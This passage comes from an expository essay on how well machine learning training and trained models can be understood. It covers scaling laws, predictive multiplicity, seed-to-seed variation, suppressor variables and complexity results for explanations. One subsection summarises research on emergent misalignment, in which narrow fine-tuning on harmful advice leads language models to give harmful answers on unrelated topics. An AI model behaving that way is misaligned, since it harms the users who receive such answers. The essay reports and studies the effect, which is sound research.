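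Nobody can yet derive the exponents reliably from the data and the architecture. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, including the number of dimensions along which the data actually vary and power laws in the structure of the task. They cite 2026 work by Cagnetta and colleagues as progress towards predicting the exponents. But other 2026 papers they cite suggest that the exponents may also depend on the architecture and the optimiser, which would make a theory based on data alone insufficient. For now, scaling laws are observed regularities, and the reason to extrapolate one to a larger network is that earlier extrapolations worked. A scaling law also predicts only the average loss, so a network can match the prediction and still treat a particular applicant badly.

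Theory has contributed more to the choice of learning rate (the step size η). Under the usual set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a value that works for a small network may be too high for a large one. Theorists wrote the learning rate as η₀ × widthᶜ, treated similar settings the same way, and asked which exponents allow training at infinite width without diverging or stalling. These exponents lead to either the lazy regime or the rich one. The set-up that leads to the rich regime is called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. In tests on transformers, the networks behind language models, the best learning rate under μP was nearly the same at every width. Developers can therefore tune a small network and reuse the settings in a large one.

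This resembles the convergence theorems for linear models, which also provide a rule, worked out beforehand, for choosing a step size. But the μP argument concerns networks of infinite width, and Simon and colleagues admit that it does not fully explain why the transfer works so well at ordinary widths. It also does not guarantee that the large network will learn the task.

### The case for a "learning mechanics"

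Simon and colleagues believe that results like these are the beginnings of a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with physics. It would describe training through aggregate quantities such as loss and sharpness, and aim for accurate predictions of the average case instead of guarantees for the worst case. Blum and Rivest's theorem is no obstacle to such a theory, because hard training sets can exist without turning up in practice. However, the theory could not provide the kind of guarantee Lipton had in mind, and Simon and colleagues expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks.

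They mainly argue that nothing about training is hidden, because anyone who runs it can write down the architecture, the data, the objective and the update rule, and can record every weight at every step. "The central challenge is not *opacity*, but *complexity*," they write. The rule is simple, but billions of parameters interact under it, and the data have a structure that nobody can describe well. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic reply by a researcher in the same field, compares this with physics, where researchers usually found the special cases before the general law. In deep learning, the general law is known but the useful special cases are missing.

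The point is correct, but knowing the equations is a weak form of understanding. Knowing the equations that govern air does not let weather forecasters predict rain a month ahead. Imbue's *Learning mechanics*, an announcement from Simon's own organisation, describes the machinery as completely legible in principle but says that no unified framework explains why training works.

Simon and colleagues call current understanding primitive and say that theory plays little role in everyday practice. Their open problems include why Adam outperforms simpler optimisers on language models, whether networks favour simple functions in some precise sense, and how to define the features a network learns. They are also partly making a case for their own work, since Jacot and Cohen are among the paper's fourteen authors.

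One objection is that competent people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that the practical success of deep learning is recent, that it has supplied new phenomena to explain and easy ways to test explanations, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Another objection is that language models are far too complicated for a theory built on toy networks. They agree that a complete account will take a long time, but point to "local" theories, such as the rules for learning rates, that already help with large models. A third objection is that only high-level behaviour matters. They reply that different levels of study can coexist, as physics, biology and psychology do.

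*Quick paper review*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these applications are weak for a paper with such a confident title, because the research has mostly reproduced phenomena that people already knew about. The reviewer makes an exception for μP, but notes that it can also be derived by experiment or from simple toy models, and that engineers said academic theories of this kind had not helped them with language models. The reviewer also objects that learning mechanics does not try to recover the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so it could succeed completely and still not be a theory of all of deep learning. This last objection matters less for algorithmic transparency, since Lipton treats understanding the trained model as a separate matter. The doubt about usefulness is more serious, because an explanation that never predicts anything new is hard to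 tell from a good fit. That doubt also affects the paper's answer to people who expect AI systems to work out the theory before humans do, which rests partly on the claim that theory is already useful. The reviewer considers that claim the weakest of the replies.

Another dispute is whether the missing explanation lies in the data or in the training procedure. A commenter on the review argues that sophisticated theories of training have explained so little about the largest models that the relevant complexity must be in the data. The reviewer replies that this was clear by 2016, when researchers showed that standard networks can fit randomly assigned labels. The same algorithm therefore reaches a low training loss whether or not there is anything to learn, and only the data determine whether the network does well on new cases. The reviewer adds that data alone can't be the explanation either,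 because a rock would learn nothing from any amount of it. Simon and colleagues also want a theory that covers both the data and the training procedure, which seems right. It implies that no guarantee about new cases can come from the training procedure alone.

### A short program and millions of weights

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights that store what it has learned about many kinds of object, and there may be no compact way to describe them. In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording therefore argued that it is much easier to understand a network through the code that produced it, including its architecture, objective and learning rule, than through its trained weights. They conjectured that the same holds for brains, and that neuroscientists should therefore pay more attention to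 learning and development.

Their argument helps explain why algorithmic transparency could be the most attainable kind for large networks. It would also apply to people if anyone found the brain's equivalent of the 100 lines. But a short program can have consequences that nobody can work out. The code for f(x) = abx and the code for a large image network are both brief, but we can calculate where training will end only for f(x) = abx. Lipton's questions concern the outcome of learning, so we cannot answer them by reading the code.

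Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, replied with a much stricter test. If someone claims that the best model for a task has 100 layers, a person who understands neural networks should be able to answer that 101 would be better. This is too strict as a requirement for understanding, because linear regression would fail it as well. The normal equations do not tell an analyst that adding x² would improve the model. Asking for predictions about networks that nobody has trained yet is still reasonable, and μP passes a modest version of this test for learning rates.

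### Lipton's verdict ten years later

Lipton's statement that "we don't understand how they work" is now too strong. Theorists can calculate the whole course of training for some deep linear networks and for infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime. For ordinary networks trained on the whole dataset at each step, they can predict the smoothed path of training quite accurately. They have also explained how gradient descent can still work with step sizes that older theorems ruled out.

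His claim that nobody can guarantee success on new problems still stands. A developer with a new dataset can choose a learning rate partly from theory and forecast the average loss from smaller runs, but cannot prove that the finished network will work. Convergence proofs for linear models don't cover performance on new data either, so the contrast here is smaller than it looks. The clearer difference is in training. An analyst can check a linear model's columns and curvature before fitting it and know whether the fit will converge to a unique solution. No comparable check exists for a large network trained on random batches with Adam.

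Uniqueness is harder to judge. Deep networks almost never have unique weights, but this need not matter if all the minima compute the same function, as they do for f(x) = abx. In nonlinear networks, different minima can compute different functions, and current theory generally cannot predict how much two equally good networks will differ on a new case. Developers can find out by training the network more than once.

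## Experiments that repeat or alter the training

Anyone who understands a learning algorithm should be able to predict what a new training run will produce. Researchers can test these predictions by training again with a different random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and often the order of the data. They can also change the data and see how the result changes. If a convex loss has a unique minimum, the seed makes no difference once training has converged. But an analyst still has to choose the features, penalty and loss, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate on average but treat individuals differently.

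### Equally accurate linear models

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where similarly accurate models make conflicting predictions. In their simplest example, 100 people have two yes-or-no features, with 25 people in each combination, and the outcome is positive for those who have exactly one of the two. A linear classifier can get at most 75 people right. Four classifiers do so, each wrong about a different group of 25. Any two of the four disagree about 50 people, and everyone gets a positive prediction from at least one classifier and a negative one from another.

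Marx and colleagues then examined eight datasets on rearrests and missed court dates in the United States. For each one, they found the linear classifier with the fewest training errors and searched for rivals whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. They define ambiguity as the share of people whose prediction is reversed by at least one rival, and discrepancy as the largest share reversed by any single rival. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the datasets. In a dataset of 5,380 people from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. One rival matched the best classifier's error rate on both training and test data, but it gave 10.3 points for being 25 or younger, while the best classifier gave 0.5. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, conflicting predictions affected 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of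 Caucasians.

The outcomes in these datasets are hard to predict, so classifiers can disagree about many people. Two yes-or-no classifiers can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the discrepancy cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. For error rates of 2% and 3%, the limit is 5%. The best classifier on the COMPAS rearrest data misclassified 32.7% of people.

Such conflicts can occur even when the optimum is unique, because the proof of uniqueness does not establish how much higher the loss is for other weights. In the earlier example with near-duplicate columns, the records (1, 1) and (2, 2.01) had outcomes 1 and 2, and the unique solution was (1, 0). The weights (0, 1) also fit almost perfectly, with a loss of only 0.00005. For a new applicant with features 1 and 3, the first set of weights predicts 1 and the second predicts 3.

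The choice of loss also matters. Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions to the COMPAS rearrest data with different mixtures of ridge and lasso penalties, so each model was optimal for its own loss. Among the competitive models, the ambiguity was 10% and the discrepancy 7%, much lower than 44% and 17%, because varying the penalty produces only some of the accurate linear classifiers. Refitting can therefore reveal a conflict but cannot rule one out. The exhaustive search can rule one out if it runs to completion, which gives linear models a kind of algorithmic transparency that the convergence proofs do not provide.

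Models that make the same yes-or-no decisions can still give different estimates of risk. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two classifiers make the same decisions on 400 cases, but for one case the first gives a risk of 9.3% and the second 40.0%. The difference would matter to a lender that sets interest rates by risk.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, see an advantage in having many good models. They study the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose training loss is within a chosen margin of the best. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. The Rashomon ratio is the set's share of all the models under consideration. In the example with 100 people, a linear classifier can label the four combinations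 of features in 14 ways. Four of these tie for best, so the ratio is 4/14, or about 29%, if each labelling counts equally.

A large Rashomon set is more likely to include a model that is also simple or fair. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods before searching for a simpler model. If the methods perform about equally well, the set may be large, and the search is more likely to succeed. The lender could then choose a score that is nearly as accurate and that a clerk can calculate by hand, although some applicants' outcomes would still depend on which score it chose.

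### Equal test scores, different behaviour

These comparisons all use cases like those in the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the cases change. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Such models may behave very differently on data from other sources.

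D'Amour and colleagues' first example is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the daily transmission rate β and the duration of infection D. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 a day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 days and with β = 0.7 and D = 2 days, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. When they fitted the model to early infections by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

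D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a linear model that predicts pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants are so closely correlated that analysts keep only one from each cluster. The researchers built 1,000 versions of the model that kept different variants. All performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on people whom the study classed as non-British. A version's rank on the British data only weakly predicted its rank on the non-British data (rank correlation 0.135), and the variants that a standard software tool selected did no better than variants picked at random.

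D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a deep network commonly used to classify images, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test set, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

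Despite their near-identical averages, two copies also gave different answers on 16% of ordinary test images. On ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed in unusual positions and settings, they differed on 51%, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Copies of a larger network with much more pre-training disagreed less, but pairs of them still differed on 25% of ObjectNet images. The copies of each network started from the same pre-trained weights, so the experiment varied only the last stage of training.

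The same study found similar variation in models meant for practical use:

- Ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera absent from the training data. Only 287 images came from that camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not easily explain the difference.
- Ten versions of a skin-condition classifier varied in accuracy on particular skin types. The variation looked systematic for only one of the four types tested, and D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory.
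- One hundred versions of the language model BERT learned to rate the similarity of sentences. Their ratings all agreed well with human ones, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between the gender they associated with an occupation and the actual share of women in it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Repeating the training with different random seeds can help locate the cause of a failure. If a misleading shortcut improves accuracy on the data, as it did in the hospital records for patients with asthma, every accurate model should tend to use it. If only some runs fail, the data are compatible with both outcomes and the seed determines which one occurs. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the runs may share a mistake, and a few dozen seeds produce only some of the models the procedure could return.

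Analysts can sometimes predict from theory that runs will differ. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a network with random, fixed first-layer weights in the limit of many units and many records. Any two random draws of these weights lead to the same error on unshifted inputs, but for each draw there is a small shift in the inputs that can triple its error while barely affecting the other's. An analyst therefore knows in advance that every run will have such a weakness, although the direction of the harmful shift depends on the random weights. For ResNet-50, nobody had derived the spread between runs beforehand, so D'Amour and colleagues had to measure it.

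### Repeated runs of language models

*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training progressed very similarly across seeds and sizes, apart from some outlier runs.

Models can all improve during training while becoming less alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models trained from five random seeds at each size, measuring how much their probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) differed. The models first grew more similar, up to about step 256, as they learned how common each word is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000, while they were starting to use context. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended about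 as far apart as they had begun. The loss fell throughout, including while the models were growing apart.

The differences were largest for rare words, where the models ended further apart than before training. The models also agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words such as "the". The average therefore understates disagreement on the words that carry most of the content. Larger models reconverged faster, which suggests that scale may help, but even the largest model here was small by current standards.

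*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly across eight seeds on many benchmarks. It still did when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Perplexity, a measure based on the average loss that scaling laws forecast, was relatively stable.

### Do separate runs form similar representations?

Two networks might reach different decisions on some cases and still organise their inputs in much the same way. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a measure for testing this, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers show both networks the same examples and record the activity in a layer of each. They then calculate how similar each pair of examples looks to the first network, do the same for the second, and compare the two tables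 of similarities. For activity tables X and Y, with each column's average subtracted, the usual version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the tables match up to scale. Reordering a network's units does not change it, which is useful because separate runs have no reason to put the same function in the same unit.

Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights, which earlier measures had failed to do. Wider networks were also more similar to each other. These results suggest that some of what a network learns is predictable even though its individual weights are not.

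In 2024 Huh and colleagues went further with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. But the evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wide layers raise CKA even when the two sets of activity are unrelated. Depth also makes a high score by chance more likely, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs.

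Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the examples in one network, which paired its activity for each image with the other network's activity for unrelated text. They repeated the whole comparison on many such shuffles and counted only similarity above chance. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for an alternative measure, the number of an example's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. They concluded that models converge on which examples are close to one another, but not on the distances between them.

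In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) disagree that the convergence is only local. They linked all the examples in each network by the shortest possible set of connections and counted the links that two networks shared. This agreement also remained after the correction and generally rose with capability, but it weakened when they also required the lengths of the links to match. They think the important distinction is between measures that compare relationships and those that compare exact distances.

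Both 2026 studies compare different kinds of model, so they are only indirect evidence of what a second run of one network would produce. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. High CKA scores between reruns are therefore harder to interpret, since two runs may look similar partly because they share an architecture. Two runs that arrange examples similarly may also make different decisions, because a small difference can put a borderline applicant on the other side of the threshold.

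### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of examples can affect its behavior well beyond the subject of those examples. Researchers now use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where narrow fine-tuning, for example on harmful advice about one subject, makes a model give harmful answers about unrelated ones.

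*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured the effect in three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data. Each model gave eight answers to each of 168 prompts from outside its training subject. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. In each model, fine-tuning also made a fixed misaligned answer more likely relative to an acceptable one in nine of ten pairs kept aside for validation. The medical model had written these answers, so the result suggests the three models changed in similar ways, though ten pairs is a small sample.

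A misalignment rate after fine-tuning can be misleading on its own. The original model may already have misbehaved, the bad answers may concern the training subject, or the model may simply have become less competent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore compares each model with its state before fine-tuning and pairs each dataset that causes misalignment with a matched harmless one. Its benchmark covers eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and measures capability, coherence and refusals separately. Earlier work had found misalignment after fine-tuning across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including one that only adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a weight matrix.

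The cause of emergent misalignment is still in dispute. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports changing the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. None of the alternative schedules produced a strong example. This suggests that the effect is not just an accident of one training path, although the search could have missed a better solution.

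The same study found that a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activity in similar directions for training and test questions, which may explain how the effect spreads. If fine-tuning does happen close to the lazy regime, theory supports these findings, because the kernel at the start of fine-tuning would govern this spread. These are steps towards algorithmic transparency, but researchers discovered the broad effect by testing fine-tuned models, and fitting such a predictor presumably requires scores from an already fine-tuned model.

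### Noise audits of professionals

Researchers cannot erase a loan officer's training and repeat it, as they can retrain a neural network with a different random seed. The closest substitute is a noise audit, which gives identical cases to professionals with similar training and measures how much their judgements differ. In 1977 William Austin and Thomas Williams gave 47 judges the same five written cases. For one burglary, the recommended sentences ranged from 30 days in jail to five years in prison. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an audit at an insurance company. When two underwriters priced the same risk, the median difference between their premiums was 55% of the average of the two, compared with the 10% or so that executives had expected.

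The audits show that people in the same profession can decide the same case differently, much as networks with the same test score can classify the same pixelated image differently. But the audits reveal less about learning than the experiments with networks do. Judges differ in temperament, education and the cases they have seen, and an audit cannot show which of these differences produced a disagreement. The same problem would arise in comparing networks that differed in architecture, data and seed all at once.

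People also vary from one occasion to the next, whereas a network with fixed weights can give the same answer every time. If each judge sees a case only once, a lasting difference between two judges looks the same as a difference in mood that day. An audit can distinguish these explanations by presenting the same case again after the judge has forgotten it. Written summaries leave out what a judge would learn in the courtroom, which could make sentences in real cases either more or less consistent than those in the audit.

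Altering the training is harder still with people. A researcher can fine-tune a copy of a language model on financial advice and compare it with the original, but an employer who sends a loan officer on a fraud course has no untrained copy of the officer for comparison. Randomly assigning many officers to the course would show its average effect on their decisions, but not how any one of them would have decided without it.

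## Mathematical results on reading a trained model

Anyone with a trained model's parameters can try to explain a decision without knowing how the model was trained. With a linear model, most people would start with the weights, taking a large weight to mean that a feature is important and the weight's sign to show the direction of the effect. Simple algebra shows that this interpretation can be wrong even when the model is perfectly accurate and the data determine its weights uniquely.

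### Suppressor variables

Suppose a disease depends on how far a patient's blood pressure lies above the normal level for the patient's age. Let s be this excess and d the normal level, and suppose they vary independently. The model's inputs are the measured pressure, x₁ = s + d, and the normal level, x₂ = d. The best model for s is x₁ − x₂, which is right for every patient. A reading of 150 gives an excess of 20 if the normal level is 130, and 5 if it is 145.

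The weights are 1 and −1, so the two inputs look equally important, although x₂ alone does not help predict s. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses this algebra to introduce suppressor variables, which improve a prediction without being related to the outcome. If s and d each have variance 1, the best linear prediction from x₂ alone has an average squared error of 1, no better than always guessing the mean. With x₁ alone the error is 0.5, and with both inputs it is zero. The medical setting is adapted from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024).

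A suppressor can even get a larger weight than an informative input. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the label is +1 or −1, x₁ is the label plus noise, and x₂ is only noise, unrelated to the label. If the two noises have correlation c and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the best linear model gives x₂ a weight that is −cσ₁/σ₂ times the weight of x₁. With c = 0.8, σ₁ = 2 and σ₂ = 0.5, that ratio is −3.2.

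Someone who knows how least squares works would expect this. The normal equations determine all the weights together to minimize the squared error, and using one feature to cancel the noise in another can reduce that error. Algorithmic transparency helps with decomposability here, because a reader who knows the learning algorithm is less likely to make a natural mistake in interpreting the weights.

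Such examples refute the idea that a weight measures the strength of association between a feature and the outcome, which is the usual reason for calling linear models decomposable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) goes too far in saying that they refute the widely accepted notion that linear models are easy to interpret. Anyone can work out x₁ − x₂ by hand, so the model is still simulatable, and the weight of −1 correctly gives the effect of changing x₂ alone. If a clerk enters a normal level that is 10 too high, the output falls by 10, whereas if the patient's normal level really rises by 10, both inputs rise by 10 and the output stays the same.

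### What the data add to the weights

In 2014 Haufe and co-workers proposed a remedy for linear models. Instead of the weight of each feature, they report its covariance with the model's output f(x):

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

In the blood pressure example, the output is s. Its covariance with x₁ = s + d is the variance of s, and its covariance with x₂ = d is zero. The list of these covariances, called a pattern, therefore gives the suppressor x₂ no importance. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) also derives a covariance of zero for the suppressor in the example with correlated noise.

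The pattern depends on the data as well as the model. If x₁ and x₂ were independent, the same weights of 1 and −1 would combine two separate pieces of evidence, and neither covariance would be zero. The lender that inherited a scorecard without its records therefore cannot tell from the points alone whether a negative weight marks a risk or cancels noise in another column.

Many popular post-hoc explanation methods have the same weakness of giving importance to suppressors. Haufe and colleagues list several, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single case, and Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. They warn that high importance for a protected attribute, such as gender, does not show that a model uses it as evidence about the outcome. The model may instead be using it to remove gender-related variation from another input. An applicant could reply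 that the model still treats two people differently when their records differ only in gender. Both points can be true, so the importance score alone is not enough to decide whether the treatment is unfair.

Deep networks can contain suppressors too. In an example from Gjølbye and colleagues, the inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The best classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), and the slope of this product with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂. Methods based on slopes therefore give x₃ some importance in almost every case, although d is unrelated to the label. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model around the case and then applies the covariance correction to nearby data. In a simulation, it reduced the importance of x₃ almost to zero. The supporting calculation assumes that features have the same correlations in the neighbourhood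 as in the whole dataset. They may not in a very small neighbourhood, and the correction then does little.

### A weight that changes sign

In Lipton's flu example, where the weight on vaccination can change sign, the problem is different because vaccination really is related to the outcome. Suppose there are 200 people with the following risks of flu:

| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
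| Frail | 30% (80 people) | 40% (20 people) |
| Not frail | 5% (20 people) | 15% (80 people) |

Vaccination lowers the risk of flu by 10 percentage points for both frail and non-frail people, so a linear model with vaccination and frailty as features gives vaccination a weight of −0.10. But 25 of the 100 vaccinated people get flu, compared with 20 of the 100 unvaccinated people, because most of the vaccinated are frail. If the model leaves out frailty, the weight on vaccination becomes +0.05.

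Least squares has a unique solution in both cases, and both weights are right for the features the model has. With the positive weight, the model correctly predicts that a person is more likely to get flu if all we know is that they were vaccinated. Concluding that vaccination causes flu would be a mistake, but nothing in the fitted model indicates this. Lipton adds that preprocessing can also change the weights. The meaning of a weight therefore depends on the features and preprocessing chosen before training.

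### Measuring interpretability by computation

A refused applicant may want to know what would have changed the decision, rather than what the weights are. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how much computation it takes to answer such questions. The models it considers have inputs and outputs that are all 0 or 1. The linear ones are perceptrons, which accept a case if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold.

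Take the rule "accept if 5x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ is at least 4.5" and the input (1, 1, 1), which scores 9 and is accepted. Barceló and colleagues study three main questions:

- **Minimum change:** how few inputs must change to reverse the decision? Changing x₁ to 0 lowers the score to 4, so the answer is one. Changing only x₂ or only x₃ would leave the score at 6 or 8.
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** what is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are? With x₁ = 1 the score is at least 5, so x₁ is enough. Together, x₂ and x₃ are not, because they reach only 4.
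- **Counting completions:** if some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to acceptance? With x₂ = 1 there are four ways to fill in x₁ and x₃, and the two with x₁ = 1 lead to acceptance.

The first two questions are easy to answer for a perceptron of any size. To find the minimum change for an accepted case, a program ranks the inputs by how much changing each would lower the score, then changes them in that order until the decision flips. To find a sufficient reason, it fixes inputs at their current values in the same order until the case would be accepted whatever values the other inputs took.

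Multilayer networks are harder because they can imitate any logical formula. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, which is logical "not". A unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is "and". A method that could answer these questions quickly for every network could therefore answer them for every formula, and some questions about formulas are among the standard hard problems of computer science. Barceló and colleagues obtained these results:

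| Question | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Minimum sufficient reason | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | polynomial time | coNP-complete | polynomial time |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | #P-complete | polynomial time |

A coNP-complete problem is an NP-complete problem with the yes and no answers swapped. For example, a single counterexample refutes a proposed sufficient reason, but a program may have to search exponentially many cases to be sure that none exists. Finding the smallest sufficient reason in a network combines this search with a search over sets of inputs, which puts it in the class Σ₂ᵖ, widely believed to be harder still. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions instead of deciding whether one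 exists.

For each question, Barceló and colleagues call one type of model more interpretable than another if answering the question for that type falls in an easier complexity class. Perceptrons are more interpretable than multilayer networks on the first three questions, if standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP hold. This supports the common belief that linear models are easier to interpret. Perceptrons are more interpretable than decision trees on some questions and less on others, so neither is more interpretable overall.

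Counting is #P-complete for both perceptrons and networks, but for perceptrons this depends on allowing very large or very precise weights. If the weights are modest whole numbers, a program can go through a perceptron's inputs one at a time and tally how many combinations reach each total. With 30 inputs and positive weights of at most 100, there are about a billion combinations but no more than 3,001 totals. For networks, counting stays #P-complete even with small whole-number weights. A program can also approximate the count efficiently for any perceptron, which is impossible for networks under standard assumptions.

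The hardness results for networks apply even with a small, fixed number of layers, so they do not separate shallow networks from deep ones. A finer analysis of the minimum-change question does separate them, and implies, for example, that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36. This result applies to networks whose weights have limited precision, and it depends on a further unproved assumption about complexity classes.

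### Questions about the whole model

In the rule above, x₂ and x₃ have weights of 3 and 1 but never affect a decision, because the score reaches the threshold of 4.5 exactly when x₁ = 1. If the threshold were 4, the input (0, 1, 1) would pass and all three inputs would matter. Whether an input ever matters therefore depends on the sums that the other weights can form.

The number of sums to check grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This resembles subset sum, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) used this connection to study global questions, about all of a model's decisions at once. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs that determines the output in every case. They proved that finding the smallest one is coNP-complete for perceptrons,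 although finding the smallest sufficient reason for a single decision takes only polynomial time.

The same global problem is also coNP-complete for multilayer networks, so linear models lose their advantage on it. For networks, it is easier than the Σ₂ᵖ-complete question about a single decision, because a single decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, while a whole model has only one. In the example, it consists of x₁ alone. A program can find it by starting with all the inputs and dropping each unnecessary one, in any order, though each check may still be slow for a network.

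Linear models also remain easier to analyze than networks on another global question, whether changing a given input would reverse every decision. This can be answered in polynomial time for perceptrons but is coNP-complete for networks. In practice, the lender can quickly explain each refusal by a linear score, even if nobody can efficiently determine which columns the score doesn't need.

### Realistic cases and combined models

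The questions so far allow any combination of inputs, including impossible ones. If the lender's columns each stand for a range of debt ratios, changing one column can produce an applicant whose ratio lies in two ranges at once. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) adds a detector, a second model that separates realistic cases from unrealistic ones, and counts only changes that lead to realistic cases.

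Suppose no real applicant has x₂ = x₃ = 1 without x₁ = 1. A linear detector can express this as x₂ + x₃ − x₁ ≤ 1. The earlier answer to the minimum-change question was to change x₁ alone, but this gives (0, 1, 1), which the detector rules out. The smallest realistic change therefore changes two inputs, for example to (0, 0, 1).

This small addition removes much of the advantage of linear models. The minimum-change question becomes NP-complete for a perceptron even if the detector is also a perceptron, because the two inequalities can require a sum to equal a target exactly, as in the subset-sum problem. If the detector is a neural network, all three main questions about a perceptron's decision fall into the same complexity class as those about a network's. Decision trees are less affected if the detector is also a tree, because a program can combine the two into one larger tree.

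Amir and colleagues acknowledge that a good detector is hard to build and may only approximate the realistic cases. Their result still undermines a common argument for linear models, because the fast explanations may refer to applicants who could not exist, and excluding those applicants can make the explanations slow to compute. Haufe and colleagues raise another problem, which a detector does not solve. A realistic change may reverse the model's decision without making the loan any safer, for instance if it alters a suppressor.

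Combining simple models has a similar effect. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, which decide by a vote among several models. With just two linear models, finding the minimum change is NP-complete and checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete. With five, finding the smallest sufficient reason is as hard as it is for a neural network. Two perceptrons whose votes are combined by a third unit have the same form as the three-unit network that Blum and Rivest proved hard to train, so a network this small can be hard both to train and to explain.

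By contrast, if an ensemble has a fixed number of decision trees, a program can find the minimum change, check a sufficient reason and count completions in polynomial time, however large the trees are. But the computation can grow quickly with each added tree, and an ensemble of many tiny trees is hard to explain. The paper therefore recommends a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations must be fast to compute. A reader who has to follow the trees by hand might prefer shallow trees, even if there are many.

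### Explanations that hold most of the time

A strict sufficient reason must work in every case, so it may have to include almost every input. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies a looser version in which the decision only has to stay the same with probability at least δ, such as 95%. The global version averages this probability over all cases.

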